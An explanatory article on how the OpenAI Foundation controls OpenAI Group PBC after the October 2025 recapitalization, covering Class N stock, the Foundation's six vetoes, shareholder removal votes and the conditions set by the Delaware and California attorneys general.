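# Nonprofit control of OpenAI after the 2025 recapitalization

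## How did a nonprofit come to control OpenAI, and what changed in 2025?

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, is a business controlled by a charity. The charity is the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware nonprofit whose legal name is OpenAI, Inc. The business is OpenAI Group PBC ("the company"), a for-profit corporation that develops and sells the models. The two took this form on October 28, 2025, when OpenAI finished what it calls its recapitalization, which replaced a company that capped its investors' profits with a corporation that has ordinary shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, examined OpenAI's plans for more than a year and chose not to oppose the final one after OpenAI accepted conditions.

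Sam Altman is the company's chief executive and a director of both organisations. The nonprofit's board fired him in November 2023, but he soon returned, and people have argued since then over whether anyone at OpenAI can overrule him.

### A charity with no owners

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others started OpenAI in December 2015 as a research lab with no products and no revenue. According to *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by former employees, legal experts and nonprofits, the founders set it up as a charity because they feared that Google, which had bought the AI lab DeepMind, would build the most powerful technology ever made and answer to shareholders. The charity's founding papers, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's register of charities, dedicate its property irrevocably to charitable purposes, rule out "the private gain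 of any person" and forbid it to issue stock, so nobody owns it. Under the original bylaws, the sitting directors elect new directors and can remove existing ones, so no outside body chooses the board.

The 2015 certificate gave the purpose as funding AI research, development and distribution for the public's benefit. OpenAI later reworded this, and its mission is now to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI can fulfil that mission without building AGI itself.

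Directors of any corporation owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care toward the organisation and its purpose. In an ordinary business, shareholders can sue directors who breach that duty. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help are often too numerous or too hard to identify to bring a case, so state law gives the attorney general the power to enforce the duty. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California also has oversight because OpenAI operates and holds assets there. In his agreement with OpenAI, California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on a state statute that makes him the main supervisor of charitable assets, including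 those of nonprofits from other states (California Attorney General, 2025).

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI raised about $137 million in cash donations. By 2019 it thought that it would need something like $10 billion to build AGI, mostly for computing power and staff, and no donor was going to supply that. In March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money. (It later became a limited liability company, or LLC.)

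The nonprofit managed this company through OpenAI GP LLC, a small entity it wholly owned, whose only role was to run the for-profit. The charity's directors therefore had full authority over the business, with no second board in between. The operating agreement put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Investors and employees signed documents accepting this, which carried a warning about it in a large purple box. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at any time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

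OpenAI also capped investors' returns. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything the company earned beyond all the investors' caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the caps with each investor and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that summer, was not among the first-round backers with the 100-times cap. OpenAI reasoned that AGI, if it came, would earn orders of magnitude more than the company owed its investors, and that the caps would send the excess to a charity meant to benefit humanity.

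### The plan to give up control, and the retreat

Five years later, OpenAI again needed more money than its structure was designed to raise. On December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning the for-profit into a Delaware public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares but no longer oversee the development of AI. It would hire a staff and make grants in fields such as health care, education and science.

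A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders, but its charter names a public purpose. Delaware law requires its directors to balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company materially affects, but does not rank the three. A director who gives the purpose little weight has probably broken no law, and only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue over the balance. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the two attorneys general, pointed out that there was no reported case of such a suit more than a decade after Delaware created the form. An attorney general can go to court when a charity's directors stray from their purpose, but has no such role in a public benefit corporation.

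OpenAI argued that it had to change its structure to raise money, because investors were willing to fund it at this scale only in exchange for conventional shares. It also complained that the old structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", although the structure had been designed to work that way. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reports that investors in the last two funding rounds could claw back $26.6 billion if OpenAI failed to shed nonprofit control by certain deadlines.

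Criticism came immediately. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" and worried that a well-funded charity on the side would make it easier for the business to become a normal company. On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. The former employees and their allies released their open letter on April 17.

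That letter contains the best version of the objection. If the charity exists to make AGI go well, control over one of the world's leading AI developers is worth more to its purpose than any sum of money, and it cannot properly sell that control. Handing the business to a public benefit corporation would also remove it from the oversight of the attorneys general, whose authority is over the charity's directors. The signatories quoted Altman, who told a Senate committee in May 2023 that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its long-term mission and listed nonprofit control and the profit caps among the reasons. They asked why the safeguards he had praised in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024.

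On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that its for-profit would still become a public benefit corporation, but that the nonprofit would control it and own a large block of its shares. Board chair Bret Taylor attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware department said it came after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The directors who now hold that control had planned five months earlier to give it up, and they changed course while the two attorneys general, who could have taken them to court, were watching.

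The critics were only partly satisfied. They wrote that May that control through shares is weaker than direct management, because a controlling shareholder can elect directors and perhaps remove them, but cannot run the business. Directors elected by the nonprofit would also have the same duty to balance profit and purpose as directors elected by investors. If the nonprofit fired its appointees for favouring profit, their replacements would face the same facts under the same duty, and might have to decide the same way. The critics therefore wanted the mission's priority written into the company's charter.

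OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) answered the April petition on May 15. It denied that OpenAI had breached any charitable trust and suggested that the petitioners were echoing Musk, who was suing OpenAI while running a rival. It also returned to the cost of competing, saying that training GPT-3 had taken over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier, and that Meta and Google planned to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion on AI in 2025. It said many potential investors had declined to put money into the capped-profit company, and argued that if OpenAI fell behind, firms with no charitable mission would end up owning AGI. The letter was more specific about control than the May 5 announcement. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the company's directors, the power to remove them "at any time, for any reason", and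 a veto over changes to the mission and over any sale of the company.

The argument from cost is a decent one for ordinary shares but was never a strong one for ending nonprofit control, and investors eventually accepted a structure that kept the nonprofit in control.

### Who owned what, and what became of the caps

OpenAI closed the deal on October 28, 2025, the day after it signed its agreement with California. It risked losing $20 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank if it missed a year-end deadline, as the journalist Jon Keegan noted. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit would now be called the OpenAI Foundation and would begin by committing $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks.

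OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the Foundation held 26 percent of the company at closing, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. Current and former employees and other investors held the other 47 percent. The Foundation is a minority shareholder, but it controls the company through Class N stock, a special class of shares that carries the right to appoint the company's directors.

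The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to obtain shares in the future. It gets shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the further the price is above that threshold, the more shares it gets. The company was worth about $500 billion at closing, so a tenfold rise would mean a value of roughly $5 trillion in 2040, or more if the company issues many new shares. OpenAI has not published how many shares the Foundation could receive. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in equity plus $26.8 billion in rights to shares, which are presumably the warrant.

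In return, the Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps. Whether that was a fair trade depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. OpenAI has never disclosed the total of the caps, so this example assumes that they entitled investors and employees to $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth nothing, while a 26 percent stake gives it $260 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the old claim would have yielded $4 trillion, while the stake yields $1.3 trillion plus whatever the warrant adds. The two arrangements break even at about $1.35 trillion, where each gives the nonprofit some $350 billion. The Foundation does better under the new terms if payouts fall below that level, and much worse if they go far above it, which is the outcome OpenAI wrote the caps for. These figures leave out the small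 capped stake that the nonprofit also held and any dilution by new shares.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his estimate that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half the shares. OpenAI replies that independent financial advisers counselled the board, which approved the terms unanimously, and that the Foundation now has wealth it can spend before AGI arrives. Jennings hired her own adviser, the investment bank Moelis, before deciding not to object. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing the caps and the warrant's full terms. But Altman's reason for dropping the caps is a little odd. He said they made sense when one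 AGI developer looked likely to dominate, but no longer do in a world of many. If no company is going to earn such sums, the caps would have cost investors hardly anything, and there was little reason to remove them.

OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI once it existed, and Microsoft's licence had excluded it. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that qualify as AGI, Fortune reported. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called this "a poignant loss", although its signatories judged the final deal overall to be a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan.

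### Two boards, nearly the same people

OpenAI had one board governing everything before the recapitalization and now has two with different duties. The members below are those it listed after the change.

| | Foundation board | Company board |
|---|---|---|
| What it governs | The charity, including its shares and its grants | The business that develops and sells the models |
| Members | Bret Taylor (chair), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman | The same people except Kolter, who attends as a non-voting observer; Taylor is chair here too |
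| Who appoints them | The sitting directors, under the original bylaws | The Foundation alone |
| What they must pursue | The mission, on behalf of the public | A balance of the mission, the people affected and the shareholders; on safety and security issues, the mission alone |

Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back the release of a model. He was deliberately kept off the company's board so that he would have a duty to the mission and none to shareholders. OpenAI also agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. Every other director sits on both boards and has a different duty on each. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid "fragmented governance". In July 2026 it appointed two more directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince,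 to both boards.

As chief executive, Altman answers to the company's board, whose members the Foundation's board chooses and can replace. Formally, he now has two boards above him instead of the one he had before 2025, but nearly the same people sit on both, including Altman himself. He reportedly took no shares in the new company, so any influence he has over it does not come from ownership. It is still unclear whether the arrangement constrains him or mainly puts in writing the powers of a board that fired him in 2023 but could not make the firing last.

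## What legal powers does the Foundation hold over the company?

The Foundation's control of the company rests mainly on the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that OpenAI filed in Delaware on October 28, 2025. The certificate binds the company, its directors and its shareholders, and a court can void a corporate act that breaches it. OpenAI also set out the main powers in an agreement it signed a day earlier with the California Attorney General (2025) (the "California memorandum"), parts of which match the certificate word for word.

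Under these documents the Foundation can choose the company's directors, dismiss them and veto a short list of decisions. It cannot run the business.

### How Class N stock works

In a simple corporation, each share carries a claim on the profits and a vote for directors, so whoever owns most of the shares chooses the board. OpenAI separated these rights. The Foundation's ordinary shares, a 26 percent stake at closing, give it a claim on the company's value. Its power over the board comes from Class N common stock, which only the Foundation holds.

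Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole stake and still control the board. Both lead nonprofits in EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that opposed the restructuring. They describe Class N as a single special share, which fits the 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock that the certificate authorises, according to Logan Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The one extra share is presumably the Foundation's.

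As the holder of Class N stock, the Foundation can appoint directors to the company's board. The Foundation's own board first votes on the appointment at a meeting, and the Foundation makes the appointment if the vote passes. No other shareholder, including Microsoft, can elect directors.

The Foundation can remove a company director in the same way, by a vote of its own board and without a shareholder meeting. OpenAI promised in May 2025 that the Foundation could do this at any time and for any reason. Paragraph 2 of the California memorandum gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. The removal power is not exclusive, since other shareholders can also remove directors.

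In practice, a removal by the Foundation would mean directors voting out a colleague, since all nine company directors whom Not For Private Gain (2026) counted in September 2026 also sat on the Foundation's board. The Foundation can remove Altman from the company's board like any other director, but the company's board decides whether he stays chief executive. Firing him takes two thirds of its nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

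### Six decisions that need the Foundation's approval

Choosing the directors gives the Foundation some influence over everything the company does, but only indirectly. On six matters it also has a veto. Under paragraph 7 of the California memorandum, as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, the company needs its written approval before it can:

1. change its Corporate Governance Guidelines, the company's rules for how its board works;
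2. change Article III of its certificate, which contains the mission;
3. agree to or complete a sale of material assets or a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that startups generally use for a merger or sale that hands the business to new owners, because investors then collect their money as if the company had closed;
4. issue more Class N stock;
5. create or issue any other stock that can vote in the election of directors, with some exceptions for a class called Class B common stock;
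6. change its certificate or bylaws in a way that hurts the holder of Class N stock disproportionately.

Only the veto over Article III directly protects the wording of the mission. Several of the other vetoes protect the Foundation's control. Without the limit on new Class N stock, for example, the company's board could create and sell enough of these shares for investors to outvote the Foundation. The veto over changes to the certificate also covers changes made "by way of merger". Otherwise, the company could avoid a provision by merging into a new corporation whose certificate omits it.

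Because the Foundation can veto a sale of the company, a buyer would need its directors' approval even if every investor wanted to accept the price. The directors have a duty to ask whether the deal serves the mission.

The parties could disagree about which assets are "material", and an amendment that reduced every shareholder's rights equally might not hurt the Foundation "disproportionately". The company can also issue Class B stock in an acquisition without the Foundation's consent. Class B stock presumably carries a vote on directors, either in removals or only if the Foundation gives up its Class N stock, because otherwise this exception to the consent requirement would be pointless.

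The vetoes can stop the company from doing something but cannot make it do anything, and they leave out most of what a business decides. The company does not need the Foundation's approval to set prices, launch products, borrow money, build data centers or lobby a legislature. It can also raise money by selling stock that carries no vote for directors. (Some of these decisions may raise safety and security issues, over which the Foundation has separate powers.)

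Nobody outside OpenAI has seen how the vetoes work in practice. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the company had taken any of the six steps without the Foundation's approval, and the company had not amended its certificate since the recapitalization. This could mean that the vetoes deter the company, or that the Foundation would approve whatever the company asked for.

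### How other shareholders can remove a director

Investors can remove directors, but only the Foundation can appoint them, including any replacements. Not For Private Gain reports that Article V of the certificate lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, and that shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than one third of the board in any twelve months.

The Foundation also votes its ordinary shares, which makes a two-thirds majority to remove a director harder to reach. If the Foundation casts its 26 out of every 100 votes against a removal, supporters of the removal need 66.7 of the remaining 74, or about 90 percent. In general, if the Foundation holds a fraction *f* of the votes and opposes a removal, the fraction of the other votes needed is (2/3) ÷ (1 − *f*).

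| Foundation's share of all votes | Share of the other votes needed for a removal | Additional votes needed to block it, as a share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| More than one third | Removal is impossible | None |
| 26% (its stake at closing) | 90% | Just over 7% |
| 22.3% (possible stake after March 2026) | 86% | Just over 11% |
| 15% | 78% | Just over 18% |
| 0% (it has sold all its ordinary shares) | 67% | Just over 33% |

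Not For Private Gain estimates the Foundation's stake at 22.3 percent. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and if it issued new shares for all of that money, every existing shareholder's percentage shrank.

At the closing percentages, the Foundation needed allies with just over 7 percent of the votes to block the removal of a director. Microsoft had roughly 27 percent, so investors could not remove a director over the Foundation's opposition without the support of Microsoft and nearly all other shareholders.

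These figures assume that every ordinary share carries one vote on removals and that shares whose owners do not vote count against the removal. Not For Private Gain also treats the Foundation's 26 percent of the shares as voting shares. If nonvoting shares held by others made up more than 22 percent of the company, the Foundation's 26 percent would carry more than a third of the votes, enough to block any removal by itself.

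On a nine-person board, the one-third limit means that investors with enough votes could remove up to three directors a year. They could remove three at once and three more twelve months later, but the Foundation would pick all six replacements. Without the limit, Not For Private Gain notes, investors could in theory dismiss each new appointee immediately, making the Foundation's power to appoint worthless.

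Investors could therefore use the removal vote to punish directors, but it would be a poor way to take over the board. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors could use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. A director deciding whether to oppose a lucrative product might well take that threat into account. For now the threat isn't very serious, because removal would require near-unanimous support from investors, but it would grow if the Foundation's stake fell. Investors in the earlier capped-profit company had no such vote.

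### What the Foundation cannot do

In describing its structure, OpenAI states that the for-profit "has always been governed and controlled by the nonprofit". That is true, but the nonprofit used to manage the business directly. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who helped write Not For Private Gain's statement, called the old arrangement "total control" in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded a week after the recapitalization.

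The Foundation's directors can no longer give the company orders. The company's own board is responsible for the business, and its executives run it day to day. If the company lobbied against a law that the Foundation's directors thought would serve the mission, they could have ordered it to stop before the recapitalization. Now they can only ask the company's directors to change course and replace them if they refuse. The replacements would have the same divided duty, unless the law raised a safety and security issue, on which directors may consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain regretted that this rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying.

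As long as the two boards have nearly the same members, directors who wanted the lobbying to stop could vote to stop it at the next meeting of the company's board. But they would be voting as company directors, and could breach their duty if they ignored the shareholders' interests.

The Foundation can still make demands of the company in one area, the resources it needs for its mission. Under the California memorandum, the company must give it the staff, research, AI models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end the agreement containing this promise without the Foundation's written consent. So the Foundation could require the company to lend it engineers or give it access to unreleased research, but it could not use this agreement to tell the company what to sell.

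OpenAI had once promised that AGI would be reserved for the nonprofit to govern, but the Foundation also no longer has that power. Under that promise, the nonprofit could have built AGI and then declined to sell it if it thought humanity would be better off.

The company can now sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft can commercialise it independently. The Foundation keeps its power to choose directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can hold back a dangerous model. It is much less clear what the Foundation could do about an AGI that was safe to release but would enrich a small group of shareholders at everyone else's expense. That outcome would be a problem for the Foundation's mission to benefit all of humanity, but it may not count as a safety and security issue. Aguilar and Bracy note that the certificate does not define the term.

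Not For Private Gain conceded that keeping AGI under nonprofit governance might have been difficult while OpenAI hoped to sell shares to the public. Few people would pay a high price for shares in an AI company that might refuse to sell its most valuable product. This explains why OpenAI gave up the arrangement, but it doesn't reduce the nonprofit's loss.

### Do the shares protect the mission or the directors?

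Technology companies commonly have special voting shares, which usually let founders sell most of the business and still choose its board. Not For Private Gain suggested that Class N stock might benefit OpenAI's directors in a similar way. If most of the Foundation's directors turned out to be loyal primarily to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire company directors would mainly strengthen their own position against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

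The history partly supports this. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk. OpenAI was still publicly planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business then, and it didn't drop that plan until May. Its leaders therefore had a reason, largely unrelated to the mission, to want special shares.

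Class N stock is very effective at preventing a takeover. A bidder that bought every ordinary share except the Foundation's would own 74 percent of the company and could remove three directors a year. But without the Foundation, it couldn't appoint their replacements, merge the company into its own business or give its own shares a vote for directors. It also couldn't buy the Foundation, which has no owners. Founders who keep control through special shares lose some of their own money if they run the company badly, but the Foundation's directors wouldn't lose money on its stake, because they don't own it.

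Defenders of such shares can reply that a mission needs protection from investors. If investors could elect the board, they would eventually elect people who put returns first and would abandon the mission once it became expensive. Aguilar and Bracy expect shareholder returns to conflict with the charity's obligations, and warn that ordinary investors will bear the cost. They mean this as a criticism, but investors in any company with a binding mission would run the same risk. Not For Private Gain also accepts that protecting the mission from investors has value, since it objects that the shareholders' removal vote weakens the nonprofit's control.

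The Foundation's directors also have a legal duty to use its Class N stock for the mission, whereas founders can generally vote their special shares to stay in charge. An attorney general could go to court if the Foundation's directors kept company directors who were undermining the mission. Such a case would be hard to win, because the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty and not merely made a debatable decision.

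The reply is right about investors, but it depends on the directors being committed to the mission. If the directors want to hold back a profitable model and the investors want it released, Class N stock protects the mission. If both want a hasty release, the shares make no difference. If the directors want the release but the investors are nervous, perhaps about lawsuits, the shares protect the directors from the investors, who are more cautious.

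Investors can also apply pressure without voting, by withholding money or hiring the company's staff. They had no vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but the directors who fired Altman could not prevent his return.

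## What did the two attorneys general require, and how much of it was new?

OpenAI also promised two state governments that the Foundation would have most of the powers it holds over the company. Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the recapitalization only after OpenAI accepted about twenty conditions, including some on the choice of directors and the safety of teenagers. Fewer than half required anything new of OpenAI. The rest restated existing powers and duties, or kept part of a power that had been broader.

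### Two reviews

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after reports that OpenAI planned to convert into a for-profit. She wrote to OpenAI asking to see the terms of any conversion before it went ahead. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) noted that she could in theory challenge the plan and that billions of dollars of investment were at stake.

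The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) quotes a spokesperson for Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings as saying that state involvement in how a corporation is set up "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. Owen Lefkon, the state's director of fraud and consumer protection, took part in the talks with OpenAI, and Jennings hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis to support him. The Delaware Department of Justice lists three aims: to stop the company's financial interests from diluting the mission, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to get the nonprofit a fair deal in money and access to OpenAI's technology.

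Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's first plan and then its revised one. The Markup (2025) reported in January that his office had asked OpenAI how it intended to move assets out of the charity. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final transaction on October 10 and 13, 2025, two weeks before the two sides signed their agreement.

### Where the two documents differ

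California and OpenAI signed a memorandum, while Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection that relies on OpenAI's commitments. The contents are nearly the same. The California memorandum has 21 numbered commitments, and Not For Private Gain matches 19 of them to paragraphs of the Delaware statement. Some of the wording is almost identical. For example, the rule to consider only the mission on safety and security issues refers to the company's "Board" in California's text and its "directors" in Delaware's.

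The two commitments with no Delaware counterpart concern California's interests. One is a statement that the Foundation holds charitable assets in California, which benefit Californians, and will carry out its charitable purpose. The other is a promise to keep both headquarters in the state. California must also get notice before either leaves.

Bonta described the second promise as a commitment that OpenAI "will remain right here in California". The memorandum is less definite, because it makes the promise subject to the Foundation's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. If the directors decided those duties required a move, OpenAI could leave after giving notice. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* says OpenAI executives had privately told the Wall Street Journal the company might leave if it didn't get its way. After the deal, Altman said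 he had assured Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued.

The promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California does little for the mission directly, but it matters to the state because OpenAI employs thousands of people there. It also helps keep OpenAI subject to California's charity law.

### What was already there

The table below sorts the 21 commitments by how they compare with OpenAI's structure from 2019 to 2025. The numbers in brackets refer to paragraphs of the California memorandum.

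| Compared with 2019–2025 | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Already in place (8) | The mission (3); the OpenAI Charter (4); the duties of the Foundation's directors (5); the charitable purpose (6); the Safety and Security Committee's oversight and approval right (9) and its power to halt releases (11); protection of teenagers (12); a company board with a majority of independent directors (15) |
| Part of a broader power or duty (4) | Choosing and removing the company's directors (2); vetoes over six decisions (7); putting the mission first on safety and security issues (8); free use of the company's staff, research and technology (13) |
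| New (9) | Headquarters in California (1); a committee chair who is not on the company's board (10); a second director who serves only the Foundation (14); company board committees made up of independent directors (16); annual public reports (17); regular meetings with the attorney general (18); 21 days' notice of major changes (19); outside experts at the Foundation's expense (20); annual training for dual directors (21) |

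The commitments in the first group change little, and their wording often makes this clear. Under paragraph 11, the Safety and Security Committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. Paragraph 9 gives the committee an approval right over the company's safety and security actions "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". That paragraph bases the committee's authority on a resolution that all the nonprofit's directors signed on September 15, 2024, more than a year earlier. Paragraph 12 requires OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures" to protect teenagers. The paragraphs on the directors' duties and the charitable purpose repeat obligations that Delaware law and the Foundation's own certificate already imposed.

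Writing these things down still had some value. Before the agreement, the nonprofit's board could presumably have reduced the committee's authority by passing another resolution, without telling anyone. Now the Foundation must give Bonta advance notice of any material change. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee its approval right, and OpenAI must send Bonta a copy. But the committee gained no new power over models, and outsiders can't tell what "current practice" was because OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract.

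When the nonprofit managed the business, it needed neither a veto over a sale nor a contract to borrow engineers, so the terms in the second group are not real gains. Not For Private Gain told the attorneys general in May 2025 that they could enforce the old structure's requirement that the mission and the Charter come before all commercial interests. The new certificate puts the mission first only on safety and security issues.

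### What was new

Three of the nine new conditions address the overlap between the two boards, a problem the recapitalization created. They keep the committee's chair and one other Foundation director off the company's board, and require training for everyone who sits on both boards.

The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training. Its stated purpose is to ensure that dual directors' duties are "to the mission, not to private or other interests". That is an odd description of a company director's job, which usually includes weighing shareholders' interests.

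The company must have separate board committees for audit and risk, for compensation, and for nominations and governance. Only independent directors may serve on them, which excludes Altman because he is an employee.

Four other conditions give the public or the attorneys general information, or help the attorneys general to use it. The Foundation must notify Bonta at least 21 days before it agrees to:

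- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- an amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so OpenAI cannot start the notice period by sending a vague one. Bonta may hire experts to review these transactions, and the Foundation, not the company, must pay their reasonable costs. Delaware's statement has similar terms, except for the headquarters notice.

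The nine new conditions mostly make it harder for OpenAI to change the arrangement without anyone noticing. None of them gives the Foundation or the attorneys general a new power to overrule the company's management.

### The promise to stop competing

In 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles on the broad distribution of benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation with others. Under long-term safety, OpenAI says it is concerned that the last stages of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. It therefore promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

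This promise would be extraordinary for most companies, since it could mean giving up their main product to help a competitor. But it follows fairly naturally from OpenAI's mission, which someone else's AGI could also fulfil. The December 2024 plan did not mention the Charter. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in Jennings's office who called it "one of the key concessions that we got".

The concession is weaker than that suggests. Paragraph 4 of the California memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out the mission. As Not For Private Gain points out, the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate, and it isn't. If the company openly abandoned the promise, an attorney general could still argue that it was no longer using the Charter's principles.

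The directors would also have broad discretion to decide that the trigger had not been met. The Charter doesn't define a value-aligned project, and few companies readily conclude that a competitor is both ahead of them and more trustworthy. A board that wanted to keep competing could also quote the Charter's section on technical leadership, which says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society.

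In 2026 it was unclear whether OpenAI still stood by its promise to step aside for a safer project. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer do so, after the company issued new principles that left the promise out. In September, the Not For Private Gain coalition found the promise still in the Charter on OpenAI's website, but little indication of how OpenAI now regarded it. The coalition wanted OpenAI to confirm the promise and explain how it would carry it out.

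This question could arise soon. Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is roughly right, a rival not far behind could easily have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI would then have to say whether that rival was close to building it first, and whether the rival was safe enough for OpenAI to help.

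### Teenagers, public reports and meetings

The condition on teenagers grew out of a dispute about ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had coached him on how to kill himself. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reports that Jennings and Bonta met OpenAI's lawyers and then wrote to the company in September about their "serious concerns", especially for children and teens. They called the recent deaths "unacceptable", argued that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and said their offices would enforce this.

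This was an ambitious use of charity law, which attorneys general more often apply to the misuse of donations than to the behaviour of a product. On October 27, the day it signed the California memorandum, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in mental health crises, according to Obsolete.

The condition is a single sentence requiring OpenAI to continue to take measures to reduce risks to "teens and others" in developing and deploying AI and AGI. It doesn't list the measures, set a standard for judging them or give a deadline, so OpenAI would clearly breach it only if it did almost nothing. But it gives the attorneys general a written commitment to cite the next time they complain about ChatGPT.

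Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. This goes beyond Delaware law, which does not require public benefit corporations to report publicly. The memorandum doesn't list what a report must contain, though, and a company asked to demonstrate its progress will probably say little about its failures. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose the value of the Foundation's warrant, the documents defining the committee's powers, and its plans for keeping the stop-and-assist promise.

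The private meetings may prove more useful. Members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must help set an agenda beforehand and provide timely information about its operations. Delaware's statement also provides for regular meetings. These meetings let officials ask about problems while they are still small, but the public cannot tell whether they do.

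### What the conditions did not save

How good the deal looks depends on what it is compared with, so the table below compares it with both the old structure and the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024. The table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's analysis.

| | 2019–2025 structure | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security issues only |
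| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | The choice of directors, safety and security decisions, and six vetoes |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The company, subject to those powers |
| What can the attorneys general oversee? | The nonprofit's management of the business | Almost nothing the business does | The Foundation's use of its powers, and the agreed conditions |
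| Does the stop-and-assist promise apply? | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but it is not in the certificate |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | All profits above the caps, plus a small stake | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26 percent of the shares, plus the warrant |

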